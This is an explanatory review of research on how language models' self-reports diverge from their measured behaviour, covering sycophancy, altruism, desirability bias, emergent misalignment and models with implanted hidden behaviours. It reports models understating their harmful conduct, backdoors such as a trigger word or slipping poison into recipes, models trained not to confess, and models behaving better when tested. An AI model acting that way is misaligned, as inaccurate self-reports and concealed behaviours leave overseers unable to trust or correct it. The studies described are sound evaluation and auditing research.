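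| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The specific questions worked far better than the Big Five, whose best correlations on the first three tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07 even within one conversation. But for sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared once the model could no longer see its own answers. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving tend to adopt it without being told to, so the questionnaire can act as a weak instruction. An auditor who put the questionnaire and the task in one chat might validate the self-report with behaviour that the questionnaire caused, which is a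 milder form of the compliance problem.

Oddly, models made more stereotyped pairings in runs where they claimed a stronger intention to avoid social bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire, and suggest that in models the claim and the behavior both come from training. The negative correlation doesn't show that the claims were too high on average, although the pattern does resemble self-flattery.

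The researchers also tried to restore the lost links between self-reports and behaviour by giving the models 30 detailed characters to play. The characters made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75 percent of the model-task combinations. Yet none of the nine models that lacked a reliable link across conversations gained one, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that customizes a chatbot's personality may therefore get a distinctive and stable self-description without distinctive behaviour.

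### A questionnaire written for chatbots

The problem may be asking language models about human traits at all. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis of which answers went together produced five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

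To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
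| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, since they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. People and model judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the self-reports correlated slightly negatively with their ratings. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

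Contreras draws a warning from the first row. Self-reported responsiveness agreed fairly well with the model judges and hardly at all with people. If a single quality lay behind all three measures, each correlation would be a product of two numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how closely the measures follow that quality. With *a* for self-reports, *b* for model judges and *c* for people,

$$r_{\text{self, people}} = ac \;\ge\; (ab)(bc) = r_{\text{self, judges}} \times r_{\text{people, judges}}.$$

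The right-hand side is about 0.31 but the left-hand side is only 0.18, which suggests that self-reports and model judges share something that people's ratings lack. With only 25 models, the difference could still be due to chance, as Contreras acknowledges. Length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the agreement.

A model's self-ratings may agree with a model judge's ratings because both models learned a similar idea of a good assistant from similar text and feedback. A researcher who relied on model judges would then conclude that the responsiveness scale worked. In studies of desirability bias, if the judge also rates assistants too favourably, the shared bias cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rating from the other, so the study can miss it.

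### When a gap is desirability bias

The evidence so far shows that self-reports often fail to track behavior. Whether models inflate their self-reports is a separate question, because a correlation does not depend on the overall level of the answers. Suppose three models give in to a user's mistaken objection in 10, 20 and 30 percent of conversations. If they predict 0, 10 and 20 percent, the correlation is perfect, but each model understates its rate by 10 points. If they predict 30, 20 and 10 percent, the correlation is −1, but their average error is zero. Contreras's correlations therefore could not reveal a bias that all 25 models shared.

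A gap between a model's self-reports and its behaviour counts as desirability bias only if the model overstates admired behaviour and understates deplored behaviour. The gap should grow with how admired or deplored the behaviour is, and vanish for neutral behaviour such as using bulleted lists. Otherwise the model may be agreeing with every statement or guessing badly. The gap also has to appear without an instruction to impress.

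One way to test this is to ask a model how often it does each of many things and then measure how often it does them. Let $s_j$ be the claimed rate of behavior *j*, $b_j$ the measured rate, and $d_j$ its desirability, with 0 for neutral. Then fit

$$s_j - b_j = \alpha + \beta d_j + \text{error}.$$

A model that overstates everything has a positive α. If a model has desirability bias, β should be positive in the uninstructed condition. Suppose a model checks its work 80 percent of the time but reports 90, and conceals mistakes 20 percent of the time but reports 10. If checking work has a desirability of 1 and concealing mistakes has a desirability of −1, β is 10 points and α is zero.

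If a model doesn't know how often it does something, that can hide the bias in its self-reports. For example, a model that rarely conceals mistakes but answers "half the time" to every question will seem biased against itself. The test therefore needs both rare and common behaviors, among the admired ones and among the deplored ones.

### Gaps with a direction

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, found that language models on average rated themselves as more altruistic than they behaved. In the study, 24 models rated statements about their own altruism on a scale from 1 to 7, then made 17 forced choices between helping themselves and helping others. The average rating was 5.65, which Andric converts to (5.65 − 1)/6 = 77.5 percent, while the models chose the generous option 65.6 percent of the time. By this measure, 75 percent of the models overstated their altruism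 by more than 5 percentage points.

The two percentages don't measure the same thing. A self-rating of 5.65 is not a prediction of generous choices in 77.5 percent of cases, and the choice rate depends on which cases the researcher includes. One choice was between keeping $100 and giving all of it away. Replacing it with a choice about giving $5 would probably have raised the behavioral score and shrunk the gap, with no change in the models. The scenarios also asked for advice to a friend, and a model could, without contradiction, rate itself as generous and advise others to look after themselves.

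Matching each claim with its own situations removes part of this problem. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rewrote questionnaire statements as advice a model might give, and built 2,262 scenarios in which a user chooses between following that advice and doing the opposite. Across 25 models, self-reports predicted recommendations poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Another model classified the replies, but it only had to identify which of two actions each reply recommended, which left less room for lenient scoring than rating responsiveness does. The self-reports on impulsiveness lean towards the socially desirable answer, though people don't always disapprove of impulsive choices, and speaking up at once is sometimes the better advice.

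Blandfort and Pawar come closest to the test needed to show desirability bias. They asked models how often they would do something, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and compared these estimates with the measured rates. They did not tell the models to make a good impression. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models understated harmful behavior by 0.19 on average, and by 0.42 on PropensityBench, which tests for misuse under pressure.

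They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", which is much like asking about an invented colleague. On six tests of harmful behavior, the models' estimates were 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of ability, where a high rate is flattering, their estimates were higher for themselves. On a measure of discrimination where neither direction looks better, the estimates did not differ. A general reluctance to discuss harm would not explain the higher ability estimates.

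This is good evidence of desirability bias, with some gaps. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison after seeing the test results, although they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate harm. Only one test covered flattering behavior and only one covered neutral behavior, so the results are weak evidence on whether the bias grows steadily with desirability. On PropensityBench, first-person questions produced constant denials whichever model they named, which looks like a learned way of answering in the first person rather than an attempt to conceal a record the model knows. But psychologists would still call it desirability bias if a person boasted out of habit without knowing the truth.

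### Models with a disposition trained in

A researcher who trains a disposition into a model knows roughly what an accurate self-report would be. Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025). In one of their tests, as described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to make risky decisions called themselves risk-seeking when asked how they choose between lotteries. The models had seen examples of the choices during training, but no description of the policy behind them. In a later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, models trained to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision could report those weights accurately.

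A model can sometimes report a trait that it acquired from examples, even a slightly unflattering one. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested a much worse trait. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure computer code, both of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. The scores are averaged over the three sizes and run from 0 (harmless) to 1.

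| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The harmful models reported much of their own harmfulness, which counts against a strong desirability bias. The result for models trained to give wrong trivia answers may overstate their self-knowledge, because such a model might call itself harmful only because that seemed the wrong answer. The models trained on insecure code don't have this problem, and their self-ratings of harmfulness also rose, though by less.

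The second row looks like under-reporting, because the retrained trivia models rated themselves nearly harmless while still producing a good deal of harmful text. The gap came mainly from the two smaller sizes, since the full GPT-4.1 had recovered to a measured score of 0.18. Retraining may have repaired the smaller models' self-descriptions faster than their behavior, which would produce a gap without any tendency to self-flattery. The scales also differ, since the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten replies to each prompt and the self-rating is an average. The retrained code models, whose two scores almost match, show no under-reporting.

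When researchers train a model to have a disposition that appears only under a narrow condition, the model usually fails to mention it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with implanted behaviors. Qwen3 models of three sizes described their implanted behaviors less than 10 percent of the time when asked general questions about unusual conduct. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make models describe such behaviors. With it, the largest of the three models described behaviors that were not in the adapter's training data 77.3 percent of the time. Even very small adapters helped, so the models probably already contained the information.

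That silence may not be self-flattery, since the implanted behaviors included harmless ones, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) suggest a simpler explanation, that models answer general questions about themselves with the stock claim that they are helpful and harmless because developers reinforced it so heavily. Their own implanted behaviors ranged from switching to French after a rare code word to slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. A stock answer omits both, although only the second would be embarrassing to admit. When the claim to be helpful and harmless is false, it may still be a form of desirability bias.

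Shenoy and colleagues also tested AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with concerning behaviors. These models are even less suitable as evidence, because their makers had trained them not to confess. Confessions need similar caution, because a model trained to confess may invent something to confess. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that where Shenoy and colleagues' adapter failed to reveal the real behavior, it produced false reports more than 95 percent of the time.

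The decisive test would compare admired and deplored traits that had been implanted equally strongly. Shenoy and colleagues built models suitable for this, training 100 on harmful roles, such as someone who downplays fire risks, and 100 on benign ones, such as a safety-minded medical expert. If the unaided models described the benign roles much more readily, desirability would be a good explanation. Training models to describe themselves more accurately is not an easy substitute for this test. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour adjusted their predictions when that behaviour changed. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before it.

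### Behavior that changes with the situation

One objection is that behavior can't serve as the standard if it also depends on the persona and the context. The sycophancy results make this objection serious because a model's sycophancy in one conversation did not predict its sycophancy in another, so there may be no stable level for a self-report to match.

The objection is stronger against correlations than against claims about averages. Suppose a model gives in to 40 of 100 users, and nobody can predict which 40. A questionnaire can't be expected to forecast its behavior in a particular conversation. But if its self-report puts the rate at about 10 in 100 for users of this kind, the report is still 30 points too low. Researchers can make self-reports and behavior comparable by specifying the situations, sampling many of them, and asking about exactly those. Blandfort and Pawar did this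 in one version of their test by showing models the same questions used to measure them. In that version, asking a model about itself instead of AI agents in general still lowered its estimates of harmful behavior, though by 0.09 rather than 0.15.

The persona also has to stay the same. If a prompt assigns the persona of a disorganized accountant for the questionnaire, it should assign the same persona for the work. This is harder to arrange when no prompt assigns a persona, because the questionnaire may elicit a different one. Contreras raises the possibility of a "survey-taking" persona, and found that rating items and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders. Claims and conduct could then differ because one persona answered the questionnaire and another did the work, even if each described itself fairly accurately. It would help to test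 this by asking for the self-description during ordinary work, for instance after an hour of programming, and measuring the behavior in a separate session so that the answer could not influence it.

A model that notices it is being tested may also behave better than it would with real users, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect this. If it does, the measured rate of harmful behavior would be too low, and the models' self-reports would understate the real rate by even more than the study found.
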